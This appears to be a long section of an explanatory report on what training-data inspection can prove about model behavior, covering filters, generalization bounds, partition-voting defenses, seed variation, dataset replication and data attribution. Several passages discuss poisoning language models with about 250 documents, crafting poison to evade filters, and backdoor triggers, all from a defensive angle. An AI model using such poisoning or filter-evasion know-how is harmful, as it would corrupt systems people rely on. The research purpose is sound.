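Unlike reading items one at a time, screening with software can compare items with one another. Larson and Leach used a program to find that 35 percent of the tobacco test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, which no one could see by looking at the test pages alone. The scratched lens in the vehicle dataset is a similar case. Each photograph of an armored vehicle is labeled correctly, so a sample of any size could pass inspection, but a program might detect that one class of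 pictures shares a mark.

Filtering software can miss harmful text. A stricter filter misses less of it but removes more harmless text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares two ways to remove text about dangerous biology. One removes any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist. The other removes those documents only if a trained classifier also flags them, which keeps more harmless documents but also lets more harmful ones through. Both methods miss documents that don't use the listed terms.

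Misses also tend to cluster in certain kinds of text. Larson and Leach tried four commercial and open-source detectors of personal data, which found between 70 and 97 percent of the pages with Social Security numbers. The missed numbers included some with no label and some in a table whose label was far above them. An average detection rate is a poor guide to how well a detector handles such layouts, and an attacker could write poisoned text to look like whatever a filter misses.

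A random sample of the data that passed a filter can reveal large failures. CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images, and its creators ran face detection on all of it so that users could blur the faces. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited a random 0.1 percent of the collection and estimated that the software had missed at least 100 million images of real faces. In the same sample, the researchers used keyword searches and manual checks to confirm 168 résumés of people with an online presence, which implies at least 136,000 in the full collection. The sample revealed these faults because, though uncommon, they numbered in the thousands or millions across the collection.

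Reviewers find more faults per hour when they search where faults are likely. In Guo's study, 61 percent of the ImageNet pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent overall. But correcting those pictures would have fixed only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. A targeted search also gives no error rate for the whole dataset. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of test questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but that had been marked wrong. The paper acknowledges that the overall error rate is still unknown without a random audit.

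Screening a dataset and then sampling what remains can still miss very rare contents. If a filter removed 60 percent of the 250 poisoned documents, 100 would remain. That was too few to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but an attacker could plant more. Auditors would also have difficulty telling how well the filter had worked. If they drew 4,000 of the remaining documents and found nothing, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 116,000 bad ones in a corpus of 155 million. Testing the filter on known examples would show only how well it catches similar documents. A certificate could honestly state which filter the developer ran and what share of known examples it caught, but not that the corpus contains no poison.

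## What does learning theory allow one to infer from data to behavior?

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that relates a model's errors on its training examples to its errors on new ones. The vehicle classifier's assurance case needed such a link between an approved dataset and an accurate model. The theory provides one, but for models of ordinary size the guarantee is usually too weak to be useful, and it covers only conditions like those in the training data. Testing the finished model on new examples gives a much tighter guarantee from far fewer examples. Inspecting the training data is more useful with certain training methods that let developers prove that a limited number of bad examples can't have changed a particular prediction.

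### What a generalization bound guarantees

A generalization bound is an upper limit on how much higher a model's error rate can be on new examples than on its training examples. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, SNCF and other organizations, give the usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + ε

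The error on new examples is an average over all the inputs the model might receive. ε is the largest gap the bound allows, and δ is the accepted risk that an unlucky set of training examples makes the guarantee false. The proof assumes the training examples come independently from the same mix of conditions that will occur in use.

The simplest version depends on how many bits it takes to write the model down. For a single model chosen before anyone sees the data, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality covers the chance that n examples make the model look better than it is by more than ε. That chance is at most e^(−2nε²). But training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every model that training might have chosen. At most 2^b models fit into b bits, so the chance that any of them looks too good is at most 2^b × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal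 to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters and a billion training examples, ε is about 2.4. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 percentage points from 300,000 photographs would require the whole vehicle classifier to fit into about 2,160 bits, or 135 parameters. Modern image classifiers typically have millions. Delseny and colleagues note that most of the older bounds are also loose at practical dataset sizes and don't explain why large neural networks perform as well as they do.

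The dataset appears in this formula only through its size. An accreditor's other findings affect whether the assumptions hold and what "error" means. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, the bound limits how often the classifier disagrees with labels of that quality, and its true error rate could be a percentage point higher than that. Independence is harder to secure because photographs from one flight resemble each other. A dataset of 300,000 photographs from 200 flights may behave more like 200 independent examples than 300,000. An accreditor could check for these problems, but even a perfect report would leave the gap at 2.4 for the billion-parameter model.

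### Bounds for language models

Because the formula includes the number of bits needed to describe a model, researchers can tighten the guarantee by compressing the model. Work on language models usually measures error as loss in bits per token. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of one in eight, its loss on that token is 3 bits. Random guessing among the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. Researchers call a guarantee, or bound, "vacuous" if the loss it guarantees is no lower than the loss from random guessing.

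Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, produced the first bounds for language models that beat guessing. They treated whole documents as the examples, because the tokens within a document are not independent. When they trained the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in a highly compressed form, they could guarantee an average loss of at most 12.12 bits on new documents. For the ordinary version, the guarantee was a useless 70.76 bits. A regulator who insisted on a provable guarantee would therefore have picked the compressed version, even though it often wrote ungrammatical sentences and its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary version.

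A corpus has far more tokens than documents, so a bound that counts tokens can cover larger models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) computes such bounds for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, compressed to 2 bits per parameter after training. On a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bounds guarantee that the 7-billion-parameter model has an average loss of at most 4.28 bits and that its top guess for the next token is wrong at most 47.5 percent of the time. The limits for the 70-billion-parameter model are looser, at 6.39 bits and 58.3 percent.

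These guarantees cover a narrower quantity than the earlier one. They average over the tokens that might have followed each passage in the collection but don't cover new passages, which are mostly what the chat assistant's users would write. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the quantity is still informative. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of it had a 97.9 percent correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

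The bounds hold even though the researchers did not know what data Meta used to train the models. The proof depends only on the compressed model's size and its loss on a known collection of text, whether or not the model was trained on that text. The collection therefore works more like a very large test set than an accredited training dataset.

Later work has tightened the bounds. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derived a bound whose largest term is proportional to the ratio of model size to training tokens, rather than to the square root of that ratio. In their worked example, a measured loss of about 2.9 bits could rise by at most about 2.6 bits. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a model uses, rather than counting its parameters. Its best bound for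 the smallest GPT-2 was 14.84 bits, which is barely better than guessing.

All of these results support a claim about how well a model predicts text, on average, in familiar conditions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of what a model writes may matter more. A good score could even be a bad sign if the corpus included harmful content. For example, a model with a low loss on instructions for making nerve agents would be good at reproducing them.

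Developers can also leave the model unchanged and search for a better prompt, the instructions it reads before answering. A prompt takes far fewer bits to specify than a model, but 100 tokens still take about 1,560. With 1,000 examples, the simple formula would allow a gap of 74 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) tightens such bounds by deciding beforehand which prompts are more plausible, so that a likely prompt takes fewer bits to specify.

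### A bound on task accuracy after reinforcement learning

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) contains the result most relevant to the assistant's last stage of training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries whose answers a program can check. They bound the share of new problems that the model solves, which is closer to what users care about than loss per token.

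They kept the bound small by counting only the change that reinforcement learning made to the model. They first trained a large change in the usual way, then trained a much smaller one to imitate it and rounded the smaller one's numbers. The result was about 14,800 times more compressible on average and kept 84 to 97 percent of the accuracy. In all four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy and above the original model's accuracy.

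Here training data do support a useful claim about behavior. An accreditor could strengthen it by checking that the problems are a fair sample of those users will bring and that the answer-checking program is correct. But the guarantee no longer holds if users bring a different mix of problems, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also assumes the original model was fixed before anyone drew the training problems. Many of the problems came from public datasets older than that model, so it may already have learned from some of them. If it did, the guarantee would not strictly hold. Someone with access to the original model's training data could check.

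### Testing on new examples

The number of bits drops out of the formula if someone tests the finished model on examples that played no part in choosing it. Only one model is then in question, so the proof doesn't have to cover all the others that training might have produced. To estimate an error rate to within ε in either direction, an evaluator needs

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent test examples. For one percentage point at 95 percent confidence, that is 18,445. The number is the same for a model of any size, whatever its training data were. To guarantee a gap of one percentage point from training data alone, the simple bound would need about 55 trillion examples for the billion-parameter model. Hoeffding's inequality is also cautious. If the vehicle classifier's error rate is near 5 percent, about 1,800 photographs give roughly the same precision.

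A test like this supports a claim about average performance under the conditions its examples came from, even if those conditions are new, such as snow. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for their own setting. They show that with enough labeled problems from a new source, the penalty for model size disappears.

The test examples still have to be a fair sample with correct labels, because a larger sample doesn't remove systematic error. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) advised defense evaluators to use new test data at each milestone, or to run the delivered model themselves so that developers never see the data. Reusing one test set to pick the best of 1,000 finished candidates raises the number of examples needed from 18,445 to about 53,000, because the guarantee has to hold for all 1,000. The number rises further if the developer uses early results to design later candidates.

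Accrediting the test dataset supports a claim about average performance better than accrediting the training dataset does. The inspections are much the same, but test data allows a tight mathematical bound on the model's average performance.

An average also treats all mistakes alike, though some are far worse than others. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a car's camera system, where missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking for one who isn't there. Evaluators can give dangerous mistakes more weight, but the guarantee then requires more test examples. If labeling a school bus as an armored vehicle counts as 100 ordinary mistakes, Hoeffding's inequality requires 10,000 times as many examples for the same precision, because a single rare mistake could shift the average so much.

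### Rare failures in aviation

Aviation needs guarantees about failures that are too rare for ordinary testing. In an illustrative analysis, Durand and colleagues allow one failure in a billion approaches for a function such as reporting the aircraft's heading. To verify that rate by the rule of three, testers would have to observe three billion approaches without a failure. The runway detector's target is much less strict, partly because other systems check its output, but verifying it would still take 30,000 approaches without a failure. The certification set came from only nine flights.

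They also tried to make the central assumption of learning theory true by design. Most of their development images came from the airports where the aircraft would operate, including alternates for diversions, so that the images would cover any runway used in service. They call this "healthy" overfitting. It seems sensible, because restricting a model's intended use to match its data is often easier than proving that it will work elsewhere. However, the weather at those runways could still differ from the weather in the images.

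Official guidance doesn't yet turn these ideas into thresholds. A NASA report meant to inform the US aviation regulator, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), lists representative data and good generalization among the evidence that certifiers need, but leaves open how much evidence would be enough for a given level of danger. Delseny and colleagues urge great care with any probability attached to a trained model, because the independence assumption may fail and safety often depends on very rare events.

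### When the conditions change

The best-known bound for a change of conditions comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, it is

error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + ½d + λ

The error in the old conditions is what an ordinary test measures. For the vehicle classifier, this might be 5 percent over summer landscapes.

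The quantity d measures how much the old and new conditions differ for models of the kind in question. Two such models may disagree more often in one set of conditions than in the other, and ½d is the largest possible difference between those two rates of disagreement across all such pairs. An accreditor could estimate d from unlabeled photographs by training a program to tell old photographs from new ones. If the best such program is right half the time, no better than chance, ½d is zero. If it is right 55 percent of the time, ½d is 0.1, and if it is always right, ½d is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

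The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single model of that kind could achieve across both sets of conditions. It is large when the correct label for the same picture differs between the two places. If one region's delivery vans looked from above just like another region's armored cars, no model could label both correctly from the image, and no one could detect the problem from the first region's photographs alone. Estimating λ requires labeled examples from the new conditions.

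A dataset accreditor could therefore estimate d from unlabeled photographs taken where the classifier will be used, but not λ. Estimating λ requires labeled photographs, and anyone with enough of those can test the classifier on them directly. The bound is also pessimistic. With a summer error of 5 percent, a 55 percent success rate at telling the two sets of photographs apart and a λ of 1 percent, it guarantees only that the error is at most 16 percent. Snow is so easy to recognize that ½d would be close to 1, and the bound would then guarantee nothing, even if the classifier did not use the ground at all. In principle the result supports a claim about performance in other conditions, but mostly when those conditions hardly differ from the original ones.

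### Counting combinations of conditions

Engineers who can't get a useful bound can still check which conditions the training data leave out. Dividing the vehicle classifier's conditions into boxes became impractical because six attributes, such as ground, weather and camera angle, produced 4,800 boxes. Combinatorial coverage is a less demanding measure that engineers borrowed from software testing, where many faults appear only when two or three particular settings occur together. An inspector checks whether each pair of values, such as "bus" with "grass" or "low sun" with "haze", appears somewhere in the data, rather than every full combination. The same six attributes produce only 259 pairs, and one photograph covers 15 of them. There are 1,423 combinations of three values.

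Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, describe a case in which this kind of count explained a surprising failure. The task was to tell whether a satellite image contained an airplane, using two datasets, one of 21,151 images and one of 10,849. A model trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one, but a model trained on the smaller set did just as well on the larger. The measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, identifies combinations that appear in one dataset but are missing from the other. According to Kuhn and colleagues, it could have predicted the result.

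This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from one pair of datasets and the explanation was found after the fact. A stronger study would compute the measure for many pairs of datasets, predict which models would lose accuracy, and only then test them. Even a reliable measure would miss attributes that nobody had listed, such as the scratched lens.

Aviation researchers have proposed other measures that depend less on such a list. Durand and colleagues describe a "distribution discriminator", from a project by EASA and the company Daedalean, which is intended to evaluate how complete a dataset is. They also describe an indicator, proposed by the US regulator, of whether training data cover a model's operating range. So far that indicator works only for a single artificial neuron, and practical networks have thousands or more.

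All of these measures describe only the data. Poor coverage is a reason to expect problems, but a model trained on data with good coverage can still perform badly.

### Proving that bad examples can't change a prediction

Developers can get a much stronger result by changing how they train. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes a defense against data poisoning in which the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and outputs the label that gets the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's contents, so adding or removing one example doesn't move the others.

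The proof is that adding or removing one example affects one part, and therefore at most one classifier's vote. A changed vote can move from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. Suppose 100 classifiers label a photograph of a vehicle, with 80 votes for "bus" and 20 for "truck". Turning that lead of 60 into a tie takes at least 30 changed votes. An attacker who added or removed up to 29 training photographs could not have changed the answer, whichever photographs they chose. Altering a photograph counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another. The proof also requires training to be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same classifier.

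Each guarantee covers one prediction, and its strength depends on the size of the lead. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the method could guarantee at least half of its test predictions against more than 500 inserted training images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small color training photographs of animals and vehicles, it could do so against only nine inserted images.

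*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers an explanation for such differences. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular input right, then voting on a dataset of N examples tolerates a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to N/n. An easy task needs few examples per classifier, so the developer can train many classifiers to vote. The paper also conjectures that no defense can do better than this by more than a constant factor. If the conjecture holds, tasks that need a lot of data will always be hard to protect.

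The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each of the 100 vehicle classifiers is trained on only a hundredth of the photographs. Training them all may take about as much computing as training one classifier on all the photographs, but every prediction requires running 100 models.

This method connects dataset inspection to an individual prediction more directly than any other learning theory result described here. Suppose the vehicle dataset has 300,000 photographs and inspectors want 95 percent confidence that an attacker planted fewer than 30. They would have to examine about 28,500 chosen at random and find none that were planted. The inspection and the vote together would then support the claim that planted photographs did not cause the classifier to label this picture a bus. This assumes that inspectors would recognize a planted photograph if they saw one.

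The guarantee also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting protects predictions on inputs that carry an attacker's trigger, provided the trigger would not have fooled models trained on clean data. The guarantee supports only a small part of a claim that an unwanted behavior will never occur, because it rules out one cause, for one input, up to a stated number of bad examples.

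The guarantee doesn't show that the prediction is right. If every photograph of an armored vehicle were taken through the same scratched lens, the scratch would appear in all 100 parts of the dataset. All 100 classifiers could learn to detect the scratch, and their unanimous vote would have the strongest possible guarantee.

The method also scales badly to language models. Guaranteeing an output against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would require a lead of more than 500 votes, so it would take more than 500 separate models. If the training text of the experiment's largest models were split among just over 500 models, each would get about 520 million tokens, and they would have to agree almost unanimously. The proof also covers only a choice among fixed labels, so the models would have to vote on every token the chat assistant wrote.

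## Does the same dataset always produce the same behavior?

No, models trained separately on the same dataset can behave very differently on rare or unfamiliar inputs, even though they usually get nearly the same average score on ordinary tests. Still, adding or removing a whole kind of example can change performance far more than repeating the training does. An accredited dataset can therefore be good evidence of how models trained on it will perform on average, but it is weaker evidence of what any one of them will do in conditions that the data barely cover.

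### Underspecification

Training involves chance because some or all of the parameters start at random values and the examples arrive in a random order. Both depend on a number called the random seed, which developers usually pick arbitrarily. Many models can fit the training data and pass the usual tests but behave differently in other situations, which is called underspecification. Chance or convenience then determines which of these models the developer gets.

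D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a simple simulated epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of about

β − 1/D

where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal the growth rate but not β or D. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a rate of 0.3. Yet in the standard equations, about 3 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40 percent in the second. More case counts from the same early weeks would hardly help. Epidemiologists need outside information, such as how long patients carry the virus.

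A neural network has millions or billions of unknown numbers instead of two. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) define an "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to perform a task as desired. In the vehicle dataset where only armored vehicles were photographed through a scratched lens, the missing information is that the labels refer to the vehicles, not the scratch. Teney and colleagues conclude that accuracy in familiar conditions can't show which model will do best in new ones without further knowledge or assumptions.

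D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict built into the data. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks may have reflected information missing from the rest of the picture, so the most accurate model for those photographs would have to use them. Every well-trained model would tend to rely on the ink, and an inspector who noticed the marks could predict this fault. If the data are merely underspecified, an inspector who sees the problem can only warn that some models may go wrong.

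### Models that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same kind of model repeatedly with different seeds. Their models included ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and BERT, a 2018 language model that developers fine-tune for particular tasks. In a similar experiment, McCoy, Min and Linzen (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on the same examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

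| Experiment | Ordinary test | Test in unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues: 50 ResNet-50 classifiers | 75.9% correct on average, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated images: 19.7% correct on average, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| D'Amour and colleagues: 100 BERT models that rate how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation between the model's gender associations and the share of women in each occupation: 0.3 to 0.7 |
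| McCoy and colleagues: 100 BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another | 83.6 to 84.8% correct | Sentences with subject and object swapped: 0.0 to 66.2% correct |

In the last row, a model has to recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Random guessing would get half of such cases right, but the models averaged only 19 percent, because many had learned to accept any second sentence made from the words of the first. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes the 100 models as falling into two groups, one that used grammar with some success and one that relied on the words alone. Inspecting the training data could not have shown which group a given model would fall into.

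However, the models differed from one another on only some sentence types. When the first sentence was passive, as in "the student was stopped by the doctor", even the best of the 100 models correctly rejected conclusions like "the student stopped the doctor" only 4 percent of the time. The models also performed similarly to one another, whether well or badly, on most of the other unusual sentence types. New conditions therefore don't always make behavior unpredictable, since sometimes every model trained on a dataset fails in the same way.

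For the second row, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five BERT models and fine-tuned each 20 times, varying the seed in both stages. Both seeds affected how strongly a model linked gender to occupation, and its score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict this. The vehicle classifier could have the same problem with equipment. In another of their experiments, two classifiers of eye disease had nearly identical calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) on four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type absent from that data.

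A small test set can make equally good models appear to differ, but this explains only some of the variation in seed experiments. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points across all inputs of that kind. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's variation therefore came from the limited test set, but nearly all of the larger model's was real. Test set size also doesn't explain the variation on the pixelated images, because with 50,000 of them it could account for a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points.

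Sometimes a change to the data removes the ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues also examined models that predict kidney injury from hospital records. Some relied heavily on the time of day, which partly reflects hospital routine. When the researchers removed the time stamps and retrained the model, it did just as well on the ordinary test. An accreditor could require such a change, but only after someone suspected that the time of day mattered.

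### Newer studies of language models

More recently, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the pretraining of language models like those behind chat assistants, though on a much smaller scale. They studied 50 training runs on the same 300 billion tokens of English text, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally similar across runs of the same size. The two exceptions were both at the largest size and had sudden spikes in loss during training.

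Individual answers varied more. Agreement between models of the same size was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For four-option questions with evenly spread answers, this means choosing the same option about 62 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from small models guessing. But models with similar average accuracy can still disagree on many questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the extreme example of two models that are each right on 60 percent of the questions but both right on only 20 percent.

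Other results fit the same pattern. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports very little variation in average loss across five runs of a 111-million-parameter model, except when the training settings made the parameters change in large steps throughout training. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models trained with and without an extra first stage. Three runs without it averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks, and the extra stage added 1.7 to 1.9 points each time. On a grammar test, the runs without the extra stage differed by up to 1.6 points, and the stage's apparent effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A developer who ran the comparison only once could have concluded that the stage either harmed or helped grammar.

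Larger models may vary less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-token probabilities differed between models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Models also agreed more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. This is encouraging for the chat assistant's ordinary answers, but less so for rare requests. Larger models don't always vary less, though, since the larger BERT varied more than the smaller one after fine-tuning. None of these studies repeated the training of a model nearly as large as today's leading ones, for which even a second run would be very expensive.

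### Repeating a collection procedure

An official might want to accredit the procedure for collecting data instead of each dataset it produces. This would save a lot of inspection if the same written procedure reliably produced equivalent datasets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested something close to this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new test images for ImageNet. They used photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave online workers the original labeling instructions.

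Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. The best one's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, so a buyer choosing between two of them would usually have made the same choice. But anyone relying on the original accuracy figure would have expected much better results on the new images.

Much depended on how the team chose from the photographs they had collected. They showed each one to at least ten workers and recorded its selection frequency, the share who agreed that it showed the labeled object. They then built three test sets from the same pool and removed the incorrect images they found. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was:

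- 11.8 points lower when they matched the original images' selection frequencies;
- 3.2 points lower when they required a selection frequency of at least 70 percent;
- 2.1 points higher when they used the photographs with the highest selection frequencies.

All three test sets could have passed an inspection of their labels, but they gave results up to 14 points apart.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per photograph, some hard photographs look easy by chance. If 60 percent of people would recognize the object, there is a 17 percent chance that at least eight of ten will. The new pool probably contained more hard photographs than ImageNet, which had already been filtered, so more of the apparently easy photographs chosen from it were hard.

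Engstrom and colleagues measured selection frequency again, with 40 workers per photograph. It averaged 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones, although the first measurements had made the new ones look slightly easier. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

This makes the classifiers look less fragile but weakens the case for accrediting a procedure. A careful team followed a well-documented process, checked the result, and still got a noticeably harder dataset. The measurements used to match the images could not reveal the difference, because the same luck had affected them. The experiment concerned test images, so it doesn't show how much a model would change if someone collected its training data again. It does suggest that an official should inspect each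 new dataset and set limits on its measured properties, using measurements that were not used to choose the examples.

### When the training data explain the behavior

The best evidence that data determine behavior comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers typically lost about 12 points of accuracy on the new test set that Recht and colleagues built, but CLIP lost about 6. It also lost less accuracy on sketches and on objects in unusual positions. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

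More accurate models tend to do better everywhere, so Fang and colleagues used a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy in new conditions − the accuracy expected there from an ImageNet classifier with the same ordinary score

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of data, the kinds of images in it, captions in training, text prompts in testing, and CLIP's training objective. In one experiment, they trained some models on captions and others on plain class labels, using the same 463,622 images. The two groups were about equally robust. In another, they used 15 million captioned images from a photo-sharing site. A CLIP model got 37.9 percent on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 percent on the shifted tests. A model that learned from the images alone, and then from class names found in a fraction of the captions, got 35.7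 and 18.8 percent. They concluded that the mix of images accounted for almost all of CLIP's robustness.

Researchers then disagreed about which feature of the data was responsible. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that CLIP still did well when trained without images that closely resembled the test images. But Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues found that millions of drawings, paintings and other artworks had remained in that training data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They built a training set of 57 million images, almost all natural photographs, and compared it with a random mix of the same size from the same source.

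| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on artwork |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 57 million random images, including some artwork | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million pieces of artwork | 39.0% | 40.8% |

A dataset inspector could have predicted this result in general terms by counting the drawings. The result also supports the coverage requirements that several engineering proposals recommend. If the vehicle classifier has to work over snow, finding snowy photographs in its training data is some evidence that it will, and finding none is a strong reason to doubt it.

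Setting a minimum number is harder. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer pieces of artwork to reach a given accuracy on artwork. The number of snowy photographs the classifier needs may likewise depend on how many summer ones it has, so a fixed minimum could be too strict for one dataset and too lenient for another. On the other hand, the best mix of photographs and artwork was similar across dataset sizes, so a developer could estimate it with small, cheap training runs. (The paper's text puts the best ratio of artwork to photographs between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1.)

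Developers of language models use data-mixture laws in a similar way. They train small models on different proportions of, say, web text, code and books, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict a larger model's loss. The formula predicts average loss, so it could help the chat assistant's developer choose how much code to include, but it wouldn't predict how the assistant would answer an unusual request about nerve agents.

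### Tracing a prediction to individual examples

Data attribution is a finer-grained approach that estimates how a model's output would change if developers removed a particular training example or gave it more weight. The exact answer requires training again without the example, which is impractical for millions of them. Datamodels, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, are one way to estimate it. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit an equation for one chosen output:

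predicted output = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_N z_N

Here z₁ is 1 if the subset included the first example and 0 if it did not, and so on for all N examples. Each weight w estimates how much its example raises or lowers the output. For the vehicle classifier, the output might be its confidence that a particular photograph shows a bus.

Datamodels need many training runs, whereas a method called TRAK starts from a few trained models and uses a simplified description of how each responds to small changes. It averages the results across those models because the result of a single training run depends partly on chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says TRAK achieves quality comparable to datamodels with much less compute. Researchers often judge such methods by whether they predict the outputs of models newly trained on random subsets of the training data, according to *Elucidating the Design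 Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026).

For large language models, estimates of how training examples affect behavior are still often unreliable. Many methods build on influence functions, which estimate the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent findings that these estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting the examples. A newer method, MAGIC, computes the influence exactly, but it has to work backward through the whole training run for every prediction it explains. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a way to share that computation across many predictions. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts a finished model to make one of its answers more likely, and separately less likely, then looks for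 the training examples whose loss changes most.

Attribution would be most useful to an accreditor after a failure. Suppose the vehicle classifier labeled a bus as an armored vehicle because the camera's lens was scratched. A good attribution method might identify the training photographs from the drone with the scratched lens, and someone looking at them together could notice the scratch. Attribution is much less useful for approving data in advance, because it needs trained models and a particular output to explain.

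*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) also points out that the influential examples may not be the ones a developer should add more of, and argues that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves pretraining decisions. A method could pass that test by helping developers raise average performance and still be unable to predict a rare behavior.

### Claims about a dataset and claims about a model

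The CLIP studies and the seed experiments are compatible because they compare different things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared datasets that differed in a whole category of images, and accuracy on artwork differed by more than 20 points. The seed experiments held the data fixed and measured the remaining variation. It was small for average performance in familiar conditions, but in some unfamiliar conditions it was large enough to separate a usable model from a useless one. Seeds are only one source of variation, because developers also choose model designs and training settings.

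A behavior claim attached to a dataset therefore has to cover every model that someone might reasonably train on it, or specify the training procedure. Suppose a developer trains 100 vehicle classifiers on the accredited photographs with a fixed procedure, and all of them reach 95 percent accuracy in summer. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95 percent confident that at most about 3 percent of further runs would fall short. If only 80 of the 100 are acceptable over snow, the developer can claim only that roughly four in five runs produce a model that is acceptable in those conditions. The user of one classifier still has to test it to find out whether it is acceptable. The Pentagon's testing manual tells evaluators to account for this kind of variation.

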